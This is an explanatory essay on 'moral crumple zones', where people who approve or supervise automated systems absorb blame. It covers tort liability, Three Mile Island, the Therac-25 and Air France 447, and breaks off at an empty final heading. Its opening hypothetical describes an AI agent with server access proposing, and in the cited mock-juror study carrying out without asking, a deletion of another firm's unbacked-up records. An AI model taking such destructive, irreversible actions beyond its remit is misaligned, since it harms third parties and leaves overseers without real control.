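# Moral crumple zones: how people who approve automated actions come to carry the blame

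## People who supervise and approve automated systems: the basic terms

Many automated systems work alongside a person who watches them or must approve their actions. When such a system does harm, that person can be blamed even if they had little power to prevent it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named people in this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Her examples came from a nuclear plant, an airliner and self-driving cars. The same problem now affects people who use AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools, such as by running commands, sending messages or making payments.

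Suppose a restaurant company has given an AI agent the password to its web server. An employee with no technical training asks the agent to find out why the website is slow. The agent finds that the disk is full and proposes deleting all order records older than a week. A box on the screen shows the command and the question "Run this command?" The employee clicks yes. Most of the deleted records belong to an electronics shop that shares the server and kept no backup. The shop loses $100,000 in profits and the cost of rebuilding its data. This story is adapted from a scenario that Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave to mock jurors in an experiment on American liability rules, but in their version the agent deleted the files without asking.

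The box is a confirmation prompt, and the employee who answers it is the approver. The firm that built the agent is the developer. The restaurant company is the deployer, because it put the agent to use and set its permissions. The shop is the victim. Nguyen and colleagues treat the developer and deployer as one firm, reasoning that two companies can settle their shares of the risk by contract. This section keeps them separate because they control different things. The developer decides when the agent asks for confirmation and what the box shows. The deployer decides who answers the box, what training that person gets, and which files the agent can reach. The agent cannot be a defendant or pay anyone, because no court treats it as a legal person.

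Who is responsible for the loss depends on the employee's role, what she could know and do when she clicked, what "responsible" means, and which liability rule a court applies.

### Doing, supervising and approving

If the employee had typed the delete command herself, most people would readily call the deletion her act. She did less than that, and her role also differs from that of a control-room operator who watches a plant run.

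Researchers have graded such arrangements for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operating undersea equipment. On the later ten-level scale that Elish uses, the computer offers no help at the lowest level and makes every decision without human input at the highest. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five roles for the person, from most to least involved. An "operator" plans and decides while the agent helps on request. A "collaborator" shares the work and can take over the agent's part at any time. A "consultant" comments on the agent's plans but may have no way to take control. An "approver" hears from the agent only when the agent cannot continue alone, such as after a failure or when it needs a password or a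 signature for a consequential action. An "observer" can read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

Three of these activities matter most for questions of blame. A person can do the task, with or without help; supervise a machine that does it; or approve single actions that the machine has already worked out. In supervision, which engineers call supervisory control, the person sets the goal, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong. Feng and colleagues show how little an approver may decide with the example of an agent that writes a research report. At the consultant level, the agent may ask what the user wants from the report, while at the approver level it has already chosen a format and asks the user to approve it.

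Supervisors and approvers hold different powers. A supervisor has to find the right moment to act, often with no signal, but can usually take the controls. The machine stops and waits for an approver, but she may be able to do little except allow or refuse the action. That gives her a clearer chance to stop one bad action than most supervisors have, though she may not be able to use it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce risk. They say an overseer can intervene only if she understands that something needs doing and has the means to do it. Together, these two conditions amount to effective control, the ability to notice that an action is wrong and to prevent it. Without them, Gaube and colleagues warn, oversight gives people responsibility but no power to prevent harm.

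Someone also chooses which of these roles the human gets. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent stop and ask at every step, or let a mediocre one run alone. They also doubt that an approval step always lowers the risk by much. They reason that an agent that needs only a simple click before it can earn money has similar risks to one that needs no click.

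### The handoff problem

Supervision is weakest at the handoff, when a person who has been watching must suddenly take over. The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process plants with some examples from the flight deck. It begins with designers who consider human operators unreliable and try to remove them. They automate whatever they can and leave operators an arbitrary collection of tasks, often hard ones, that the designers could not work out how to automate.

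Bainbridge then pointed out that manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching an automated plant may have become an inexperienced one. He takes over because something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual, and he is out of practice. Knowledge of the plant is also harder to recall when he rarely uses it, and he needs time to build a working picture of the process. Operators of manual plants, she noted, might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who must act at once on an automated plant has only minimal information.

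Bainbridge cited vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also pointed out that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well, which she called "an impossible task". The operator cannot follow the computer's calculations in real time, so he can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and he may have no sound basis for that judgment either.

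She recommended that the machine shut a plant down automatically if doing so is cheap and simple. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Operators need alarms and regular practice at the controls or in a simulator. Systems that rarely fail may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

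The paper reports no new experiment. Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies and from plants she knew, and her argument applies only partly to a confirmation prompt. The agent waits for the restaurant employee's answer, so she can take ten seconds or ten minutes, unlike someone taking over the controls of a failing machine. Bainbridge herself concluded that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, so it is fair to expect more of an approver than of a driver with two seconds to react. The extra time helps less, though, if the employee has not followed the agent's earlier steps and would not understand them if she had. She asked the agent for help because she could not fix a server herself, and now she has to judge its proposed fix. Feng and colleagues list meaningless rubber-stamping among the open questions about the approver role, because users who have stopped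 paying attention approve with less care.

### Five senses of "responsible"

People may agree on every fact about the employee and still disagree about whether the employee is responsible, because they use the word "responsible" in different senses. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates these senses with a scheme taken from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Applying the scheme to the deleted records produces five questions with different answers.

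*Did she cause the harm?* Yes, but her click was not the only cause. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Her click meets this test because the other conditions would not have produced the loss without it. The same is true of the agent's proposal, the company's decision to hand over the password, and the missing backup, so causation alone cannot single out the person who clicked.

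Role responsibility covers the duties that come with a position. If the company told the employee to review every command, checking was her job. If it only gave her the agent, nobody may have had that duty. *What's my role?* (2024) lists unassigned, duplicated and uncommunicated responsibilities as typical failures. Porter and colleagues say an assigned role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the holder's abilities and support, and free of conflict with her other duties. As an example of an unrealistic role, they cite expecting a human to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly. Asking an untrained employee to vet server commands looks unrealistic for a similar reason.

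*Does she owe an explanation?* It is reasonable to ask people for their reasons when an outcome came from their own voluntary act. Porter and colleagues hold that, besides causing the outcome, the employee must have had a practical choice (the control condition) and been able to reasonably foresee the consequences (the knowledge condition). She could have clicked no. What she could foresee depends largely on what the box showed. She could have learned almost nothing from a line of code, but a sentence saying that the command would permanently delete another firm's orders would have been enough.

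*Does she deserve blame?* She does only if she owes an explanation and also failed to meet a moral duty or a reasonable standard of care. She may owe an explanation and have a good one, for example that she asked whether the shop needed the files and its owner told her to go ahead. If instead she clicked without reading a plain warning, her explanation will not help her much. There are no settled terms for these two senses of responsibility. Porter and colleagues reserve "accountability" for blame, while the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, as *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) presents it, defines moral responsibility by asking who is accountable or answerable, which covers both senses.

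*Does she owe compensation?* This is a question of legal liability, which need not coincide with any of the other kinds of responsibility. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a necessary condition of liability, but *What's my role?* points out that a party can be vicariously responsible (responsible for someone else's act) without having contributed to the harm. The usual example is an employer, which may have to pay compensation for an employee's click even if its managers had nothing to do with it.

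Laypeople draw some of these distinctions too. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI-assisted bail decisions, participants attributed tasks, authority and obligations more to humans than to AI systems, but attributed causation, blame and liability to both about equally. The researchers suspect that the liability ratings were low because people may not think anyone owes compensation in bail cases. The liability result is therefore a weak guide to cases like the shop's, where the main loss is money.

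### Who pays: the basic liability rules

The shop's claim falls under tort law, the rules about compensation for wrongful harm. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, so it varies by state.

Negligence is liability for carelessness. Under the elements listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the defendant must have owed the victim a duty, breached it, and thereby caused an injury that the law recognises. The harm must also be of a kind that the defendant could reasonably anticipate. The employee owes 100,000 dollars if she alone was careless and nothing if she took reasonable care. Courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses such as lost revenue, so the shop's lawyers would probably argue that deleted records are damaged property.

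Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. Its best-known form covers defective products. A developer whose defective product causes a loss of 100,000 dollars owes that amount, however careful its engineers were. One rationale is that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than the person it injures. According to Nguyen and colleagues, no American jurisdiction has enacted a strict liability rule for AI products, while the European Union applies one to AI products released from 9 December 2026.

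Comparative fault divides a loss in proportion to each party's share of the fault. If a jury assigns 10 percent of the fault to the shop for keeping no backup, 20 percent to the employee, 30 percent to the restaurant company and 40 percent to the developer, the shop recovers $90,000 of its $100,000 loss. Under the older, harsher rule of contributory negligence, the shop would recover nothing because of its 10 percent share. Many states use a compromise that bars recovery only when the victim's share reaches about half.

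Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, here 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 dollars, so if the developer is bankrupt, the shop goes without the 40,000. Joint and several liability moves that risk to the defendants by letting the shop recover the whole 90,000 dollars from any one of them. IRMI's insurance glossary entry *joint and several liability* explains that a defendant's degree of fault makes no difference, although the victim cannot collect twice. A developer that paid everything could then ask the others for 50,000 dollars back, which LSD.Law's *joint and several liability* calls seeking contribution. The rule does not favour individuals, since in principle the shop could demand all 90,000 dollars from the employee, who was 20 percent at fault.

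In practice it would seek payment from her employer, which may be liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their work. The restaurant company would then pay her 20 percent as well as its own 30, or 50,000 dollars in total. Combining the shares can also matter in states that reserve joint and several liability for defendants above a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a Pennsylvania court added an employee's 19 percent to the employer's 45, putting the employer above the state's 60 percent threshold. A freelancer who clicked yes on the same box would have no employer to pay her share.

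## What a moral crumple zone is

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly hold someone responsible for the actions of an automated system that the person had little control over. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but in her cases the operator takes the blame and the system's reputation is protected.

The definition makes three claims. First, the person blamed had limited control, but the operators she writes about could all do something, and some of what they did made matters worse. Second, the blame is misplaced, because it falls on the person nearest the machine while people with as much control or more escape it. Third, the technology benefits, because people go on thinking of the machine as sound and come to see the human as its faulty part.

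A person can become a moral crumple zone without anyone planning it. Elish writes that this can happen "accidentally or intentionally", and her wording moved towards that position over time. She first presented the idea in 2015–16 to We Robot, a conference on robotics and law. *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, the University of Miami School of Law's abstract for her April 2016 talk there, describes the human as a component "intended to bear the brunt" of the penalties, which fits poorly with "accidentally" in the same sentence. The 2019 paper drops the word "intended". A critic can therefore apply the term without proof that a firm planned to blame its staff. An approval log with an employee's name beside every command could lead an inquiry to focus on her, even if engineers added the log only to trace errors.

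Elish also limits her claim to public perceptions of blame, mainly American ones, and leaves theories of legal liability aside. A person can be a moral crumple zone without owing money. The restaurant employee who approved the deletion might lose her job even if her employer pays all the compensation. Perceptions can also affect the law. Elish expects them to influence formal decisions through press coverage and accident reports, and she notes that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights.

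### Three Mile Island

Her oldest case is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. In this kind of reactor, one circuit of water carries heat from the core to a second circuit, where water turns to steam and drives a turbine. At about four in the morning, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow in the second circuit. As designed, the reactor and turbine shut down, and backup pumps started within seconds.

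A relief valve had opened to release pressure, as it should, but it jammed open and cooling water drained out through it. The backup supply could not replace the lost water because workers had left valves on its pipes closed after a test two days earlier, and nobody had noticed.

The control room operators faced many alarms at once, and no instrument showed how much cooling water was left. They had to infer the amount from a separate tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the remaining emergency pumps, overriding the automatic system that had started them. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the core melted.

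Other people had contributed to this. The clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down to deal with it. The workers who tested the valves had followed instructions that cut corners to save time and money. The control room's designers had left out the reading the operators most needed.

Early press coverage focused on the operators. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story in May opened by reporting that the operators had unintentionally made a small accident much worse because they did not understand the state of the reactor. It mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made the plant hard to control. Twenty years later, the journalist Mike Gray said in a television documentary that the plant would have saved itself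 if the operators had left the pumps alone.

A presidential commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, also investigated. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* first attributes the accident to "human, institutional, and mechanical failures". It then states that equipment failures started the accident and helped to keep the staff from recognising the state of the plant, and that deficient training had left them unprepared. But the commissioners also found that the staff had made improper decisions and had turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious one.

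Elish quotes a different passage, in which the commission said the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor. She takes this as a sign that even the official report contrasted failing humans with working machines, although she acknowledges that the report also described systemic problems. The surrounding sentences make the quotation weaker evidence than she suggests. Just before it, the Kemeny Commission explained that "people-related problems" included the whole system that manufactures, operates and regulates nuclear plants, as well as the shortcomings of individuals. Just after it, the commission listed the humans it meant: the plant's operators, the managers of the key organisation, and the regulator.

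The headlines therefore support Elish better than the commission does. Still, others could have narrowed the commission's broad finding as they repeated it. Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* put the commission's phrase in its headline, and someone who read only that would probably have thought of the operators. Elish observes that "human error" generally means an error by the operator, although designers and managers are human as well.

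Three Mile Island is a less convincing example of a technology whose reputation survived. Accounts like Gray's made the automatic safety system look good, but Elish herself says the accident profoundly shaped the course of the American nuclear industry. Although blaming the operators may have protected the belief that this plant would have been safe if they had not interfered, it did not save the industry from the consequences of the accident.

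### The Therac-25

For contrast, Elish turns to the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. It gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and three of them died from the effects. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government records.

The best-documented overdoses took place at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray treatment when she meant "e" for electrons. She noticed at once, corrected the letter and confirmed the other settings. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a software flaw could make it miss a correction made during that time. Her screen showed the right treatment, but the machine had kept some of its settings for X-rays, which need a far stronger beam.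 The patient's prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second.

The machine then paused and displayed "Malfunction 54". She pressed "P" for "proceed", and the beam hit the patient again as he was getting up to find help.

She could have been blamed for that keystroke, because she had seen an error message and carried on. But the manual did not explain the message, and according to the screen, the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units of radiation requested. The video monitor was off and the intercom was broken. Operators could press "P" up to five times before the machine required a full reset, and pauses were so common that a therapist at another clinic counted about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her instructors had told her of "so many safety mechanisms"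 that she thought it virtually impossible to overdose anyone. Pressing "P" was close to approving a confirmation prompt, because the machine had stopped with a message the operator could not interpret and she needed only one key to continue.

Blame fell instead on the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. After a second patient suffered burns at Tyler on 11 April, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They found that the fault appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until Hager told them to type faster. On 2 May the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medical devices, declared the machine defective, and in June the *New York Times* attributed a patient's death to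 a "Computer Mistake".

The Therac-20, an older model, contained the same software error. Students learning to use one in Chicago made all kinds of editing mistakes and blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, but they hurt nobody because the machine had separate electrical circuits that stopped the beam from turning on. For the Therac-25, AECL had relied largely on software to do that job. Similar mistakes could be fatal on that machine, which is strong evidence that the design mattered more than the typing.

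An operator can become a moral crumple zone only once people acknowledge that an accident has happened. For most of the year before Hager's discovery, they didn't, and nobody took the blame. When the first patient said the machine had burned her, the technician told her that was impossible. In February 1986 AECL assured a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused another patient's injury. The staff there even x-rayed the patient's heating pad before settling on "cause unknown".

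### When the operator is likely to take the blame

From these cases Elish infers some conditions under which moral crumple zones are likely to form. The first is the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident, when journalists need an explanation and investigators do not yet have one. Three Mile Island was national news straight away, whereas the Therac-25 reached the newspapers after experts had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish says that nearly two years passed between the first overdose and the publicity, but Leveson and Turner's dates put the newspaper story she cites just over one year after the overdose. Her argument still holds, because the FDA had declared the machine defective seven weeks before that story appeared.

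Blame also depends on what the operator could see. The Therac-25 operators, in Elish's account, had no way of knowing the machine had malfunctioned unless a patient complained of pain. At Three Mile Island, the operators knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it. The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, had enough information to react but were in a poor position to use it. People who had some warning are easier to blame, because an outsider who knows the outcome can say what they ought to have understood. Approvers will usually be in this group, since a confirmation prompt is a kind of warning.

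Elish also asks whether the system failed or worked as designed. The Therac-25 did not do what its makers intended, so the fault was easy to locate. At Three Mile Island, she argues, the system performed as designed, and the problems were its design and poor maintenance. The distinction is blurry, since a jammed valve is a mechanical failure by any ordinary standard. It still matters, because cases like the Therac-25 may be rare. Leveson and Turner call those accidents "fairly unique" in involving coding errors. Most computer-related accidents, they write, come from errors in the requirements, where the software meets its specification but the specification left something out. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the same lesson to AI, arguing that many accidents happen even though every part works as intended. An investigator who looks only for a broken part will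 find none in such a case, and may blame the operator instead.

These conditions are plausible guesses drawn from very few accidents. Three Mile Island and the Therac-25 differ on all of them at once, so we cannot tell from the comparison which one protected the Therac-25 operators. They also differ in ways Elish does not discuss. For example, Hager could repeat the error at will, but nobody could rerun a meltdown. An official inquiry does not seem to have been the deciding factor. Three Mile Island had a presidential commission, while according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, the Therac-25 never had an official investigation.

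### Missing blame and misplaced blame

"Responsibility gap", "the problem of many hands" and "accountability sink" describe cases where harm happens in a complex system and nobody answers for it. "Scapegoat", "liability sponge" and "moral crumple zone" are terms for a person who is wrongly blamed or who takes more than her share of the blame.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004 to describe a problem with machines that learn from experience. He argued that if neither the maker nor the user can predict or control what such a machine will do, neither meets the usual conditions for being responsible for its actions. The gap concerns who deserves blame, so it remains even if a newspaper blames someone.

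The problem of many hands can arise without a machine that learns. In a 1996 article, Helen Nissenbaum listed it among four barriers to accountability for computer systems, along with bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and firms that own software without being liable for it. As Elish recounts, Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, which involved so many programmers and executives that it was hard to tell which individuals were responsible. Elish can treat the same accidents as a case in which blame reached the right place because she is looking at the firm, while Nissenbaum, who is looking at the people inside it, can treat them as a case in which blame got lost. The evidence supports both views. Leveson and Turner report that a single person wrote the software over several years and left AECL in 1986. In one lawsuit, none of the AECL employees questioned could say anything about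 his education or experience. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had also left residual software errors out of its calculations, which was a decision about the product as a whole.

*The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), by Dan Davies, describes a feature of organisations called an accountability sink. A company hands a decision to a rule or procedure, so the employee who delivers the decision cannot change it and nobody above her has to defend it. Customers may still shout at her. If they also come to believe the decision was her fault, the company has a moral crumple zone as well as an accountability sink.

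Elish describes the relation between the two groups in a similar way. Her concept explains how operators absorb responsibility once a gap in accountability exists, not why such gaps arise. This distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Requiring a named person to sign off each decision ensures that someone can be blamed, but the blame is misplaced if that person cannot judge what she signs.

Elish treats "liability sponge" as a near-synonym for "moral crumple zone", but a sponge only absorbs, while a crumple zone also protects something else. A scapegoat is ordinarily someone whom others choose to blame, and who may have had nothing to do with the harm. Elish insists that a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat because the structure of the system itself directs blame towards the nearest operator. The operator usually contributed to the accident, which makes the blame harder to dispute.

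### Operators who did make mistakes

One objection is that the operators often were at fault. At Three Mile Island they shut off pumps that would have cooled the core, and the Kemeny Commission, which had far more evidence than any newspaper, called the human failures decisive. On this view, "moral crumple zone" is a sympathetic name for a person who made a serious mistake in a job that exists to prevent such mistakes. Blaming people who err can also be defended on practical grounds, because a professional, unlike a machine, can learn from a reprimand.

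Elish accepts most of this. She writes that the operators' actions "without a doubt" helped to cause the accident and made it worse, and that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable because machines cannot be. She objects to how much of the blame the operators receive and to what the story leaves out. Gray was right that the plant would probably have been safe if the operators had left the pumps running. But it would also have been safer if the relief valve had closed, if an instrument had shown the water level, or if the managers had dealt with the clogged pipe. A story that mentions only the operators can therefore be wrong about who was responsible, even if every sentence in it is true.

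The argument from omission is stronger than the argument from proportion, because anyone can check whether a report mentions the control room's design. Anyone who says that operators took more than their share of the blame needs some idea of what that share was, and Elish offers no way to measure control. Two people could agree on every event at Three Mile Island and still disagree about whether the operators deserved a tenth of the blame or half of it.

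Kroll and colleagues suggest that investigators should generally start by assuming that the people running a system acted in good faith and made the best judgments they could with the information they had. This presumption is sensible because it corrects for hindsight, which makes a confusing situation look clear, and directs investigators to what the operators could actually see. But some operators are careless, and if investigators could never conclude that, the presumption would protect careless operators over the people they hurt.

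### Evidence that a case is not a crumple zone

The concept could be stretched to fit every case, because every operator works within limits that somebody else set, and a determined defender can always find a designer or manager to share the blame. Elish, however, says that not every automated system has a moral crumple zone. She gives no test for telling the cases apart, but her definition suggests several kinds of evidence that would count against calling a case a moral crumple zone.

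The most direct evidence would show that the operator had effective control, such as records that the display was accurate and that she had the training, time and authority to act on it. Better still, investigators could test other people with the same training on the same display. If nearly all of them notice the problem and stop, the operator who did not is probably not a moral crumple zone. If most of them make the same mistake, the design is more likely at fault. The Therac-20 comparison instead kept the users' habits the same and changed the machine. Evidence that an operator had deliberately switched off a safeguard, or had ignored a warning she understood, would also count heavily against her.

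A second way to rebut the claim is to show that the blame was spread fairly. Elish's evidence about the press is a few headlines and news stories, which are suggestive but may not be typical. A researcher could collect all the coverage of an accident over several years and record how often and how prominently it names the operators, designers, managers and regulators. The result might change with time, since Elish notes that later accounts of Three Mile Island complicated the early story. The researcher would also need to record the consequences, because an operator may be the only one to face charges or lose a job even when the press names her employer too.

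What happened to the technology would also matter. The manufacturer of the Therac-25 recalled it in 1987 and added hardware safeguards against software errors. A firm that dismisses an operator and leaves the product unchanged gives more cause for suspicion, although an unchanged product proves little if nothing was wrong with it.

These tests could give either result for the restaurant employee. If other untrained employees shown the same box also clicked yes, she would look like a crumple zone once people blamed her and forgot the firms that had put her in that position. If she had understood a plain warning and clicked anyway, she would have had effective control over that deletion. The restaurant company might still deserve blame for giving the agent its password, but she would deserve a good deal of it too.

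## Final authority without full control: airline pilots

Airline pilots are a harder test of the idea than the restaurant employee, because they have the training, the licence and the authority to step in when automation fails. American law also assigns responsibility in advance. Under 14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, she may break the general flight rules as far as necessary, but she must explain herself in writing if the regulator asks. *Who's the boss*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, warns that there is "no passing the buck" and compares the pilot's power to that of ships' captains in the days of sail.

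The rule does not mention autopilots, so the pilot in command has the same responsibility whether she flies by hand or watches software do it. Its wording has not changed in decades, although software now does most of the flying.

### Court cases about autopilots

*Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) traces how American courts assigned liability as autopilots did more of the flying. Lawrence Sperry's autopilot first flew successfully in 1913. In 1947 an American military aircraft crossed the Atlantic using a program stored on punched cards, while most of the crew had so little to do that they played cards and read books. Lawsuits over autopilots began in the 1950s. Elish and Hwang found that liability mostly stayed with airlines and pilots, although they had expected the systems' designers to take on more of it as the systems did more of the work.

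Courts have blamed several pilots for leaving the autopilot off. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a large jet. The plaintiff blamed the air traffic controllers, but the court blamed the pilot for not using the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence. A court in Washington State reached a similar result in 1981 after a pilot who was flying by hand entered cloud and spiralled to the ground.

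Manufacturers could defend themselves with their manuals. *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962) arose from an airliner's crash into a mountain. The plaintiff argued that the crew had switched off the autopilot without knowing it, because the switch had no guard. Bendix, the autopilot's manufacturer, warned in its manual that this could happen. The court ruled for Bendix, holding that the design did include a guard, one that warned of a careless operation but did not prevent it.

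Some cases went the other way. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), a malfunctioning autopilot threw the aircraft into a sudden manoeuvre and injured a passenger. A California appeal court ruled that the airline had to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. Elish and Hwang call this strict liability, but it is milder than that, because the airline could escape liability by proving such a cause. In *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft*, an appeal court upheld a verdict against the aircraft's manufacturer because there was good evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned.

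These cases support only part of the argument. A pilot who could have switched on an autopilot but chose not to is a poor example of someone blamed for what he could not control. The cases do show that a pilot can be at fault either for relying on the machine or for declining to use it. Elish and Hwang also acknowledge that the airline usually shares the pilot's legal responsibility.

Their best evidence is that autopilot failures are hard to prove. Crashes tend to destroy the parts that would show whether an autopilot failed, and electronic malfunctions are harder to establish than mechanical ones. Two aviation lawyers told them that plaintiffs very rarely win against autopilot manufacturers. That is expert opinion rather than a count of cases, but it fits the incentives, because the pilot's conduct is often the easiest thing left to criticise when nobody can prove what the machine did.

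Accident investigators blamed pilots in the same way long before modern automation. In 1934 both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed shortly after take-off. Federal investigators gave pilot error as the probable cause because the pilot had not tried the right fuel tank. They also found that the fuel gauge had not worked properly and that supervisors had put the aircraft into service without determining how much fuel it used, but listed these only as contributing errors.

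### Air France Flight 447

Elish's main aviation example is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The American rule did not apply to this French flight, but the pilots were in the position it describes. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigator, reconstructs the last minutes of the flight from recorders recovered after 23 months on the seabed.

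An A330 pilot's stick sends commands to computers, which then move the control surfaces. Under the usual set of software rules, called normal law, the computers refuse any command that would cause a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. When the computers lack reliable sensor readings, they switch to alternate law, which has no such protection. In 1986 an aviation expert told an American newspaper that the system on the A320, an earlier Airbus, would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot", though this was not true in alternate law.

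The captain, who had almost 11,000 flying hours, left the cockpit for a rest at about 2:02 a.m. Greenwich time. Of the two copilots who remained, the one flying had 2,936 hours and the other had 6,547. At 2:10:05, at 35,000 feet, the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed on one display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight controls changed to alternate law.

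"I have the controls," said the copilot who was flying. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and as he tried to level it, he also pulled the nose up sharply. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, his colleague said that they had lost the speeds and the protections. There was a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but neither man called for it. The colleague told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose a little, but the aircraft kept climbing, to about 38,000 feet, and slowed down.

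At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down, but the copilot added thrust and kept pulling up. When the captain returned about 50 seconds later, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still raised.

Then the stall warning stopped, although the stall was getting worse. The warning depended on sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The designers had programmed the computers to reject these readings whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, and the stall was now so deep that it had dropped below that limit. When the copilot pushed the nose down, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by pulling up, which stopped the warning. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot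 disconnected.

A warning that sounds when the pilot does the right thing and stops when he does the wrong thing is strong evidence of bad design, but it probably did not decide the outcome. Elish writes that the crew could in theory still have recovered the plane easily after the captain returned, but the investigators judged that it was doubtless too late by then. The strongest evidence against the crew comes from earlier, when the warning sounded correctly for 54 seconds and neither copilot mentioned it.

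### What the investigators found

The BEA summarised the accident as six events. One was the disagreement between the speed measurements, and the other five were things the crew did or failed to do, such as making the wrong control inputs and never recognising the stall. A second list explained those events, and much of it concerned training, cockpit design and the handling of earlier incidents. A journalist who used only the first list could write an accurate story that blamed the pilots.

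Elish found that American news outlets did roughly this. CNN, for example, left the known problem with the speed sensors to the second half of its story. By contrast, *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012), from the German public broadcaster DW, put both causes in its headline and opened with faulty sensors and inadequate training. These stories are too few to establish how the world's press treated the crew, but they show that reporters could cover the investigators' findings without singling out the pilots.

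The crew needed to fly by hand at high altitude and follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed, but neither copilot had practised either skill at that altitude. They had practised stalls in a simulator, but at low altitude and knowing that a stall was coming. The captain had left the cockpit without giving specific instructions for the stormy region ahead. He had implicitly put the less experienced copilot in charge, but the other soon took the lead without any formal transfer of command.

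The cockpit displays made the problem harder to diagnose. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but the crew saw a quick succession of messages about the consequences and none about the disagreement itself. The flight director, a pair of bars that guides the pilot's inputs, vanished and reappeared several times, and may have encouraged the copilot to keep the nose up. No instrument showed the angle at which the wings met the air.

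People outside the cockpit had known that the sensors could fail. Airbus and Air France had decided to replace that model after earlier incidents in which airspeed readings were lost, and the first aircraft received its new sensors on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. The European regulator had reviewed the same incidents and confirmed that the failure was severe, but decided not to make the replacement compulsory.

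Those incidents allow a rough comparison with other crews who faced the same problem, which the Three Mile Island case lacked. BEA found that crews had repeatedly failed to apply the airspeed procedure and had tended to dismiss the first brief stall warnings as false. It concluded that other crews might well react to those warnings as the crew of Flight 447 did. This suggests problems with the training and the design. But the earlier incidents had not led to any significant departure from the flight path, so the comparison does not excuse the long climb or the continued pulling up. It suggests that the crew's first mistakes were predictable but that their later ones were unusually bad.

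### How certification leaves the pilot with the fault

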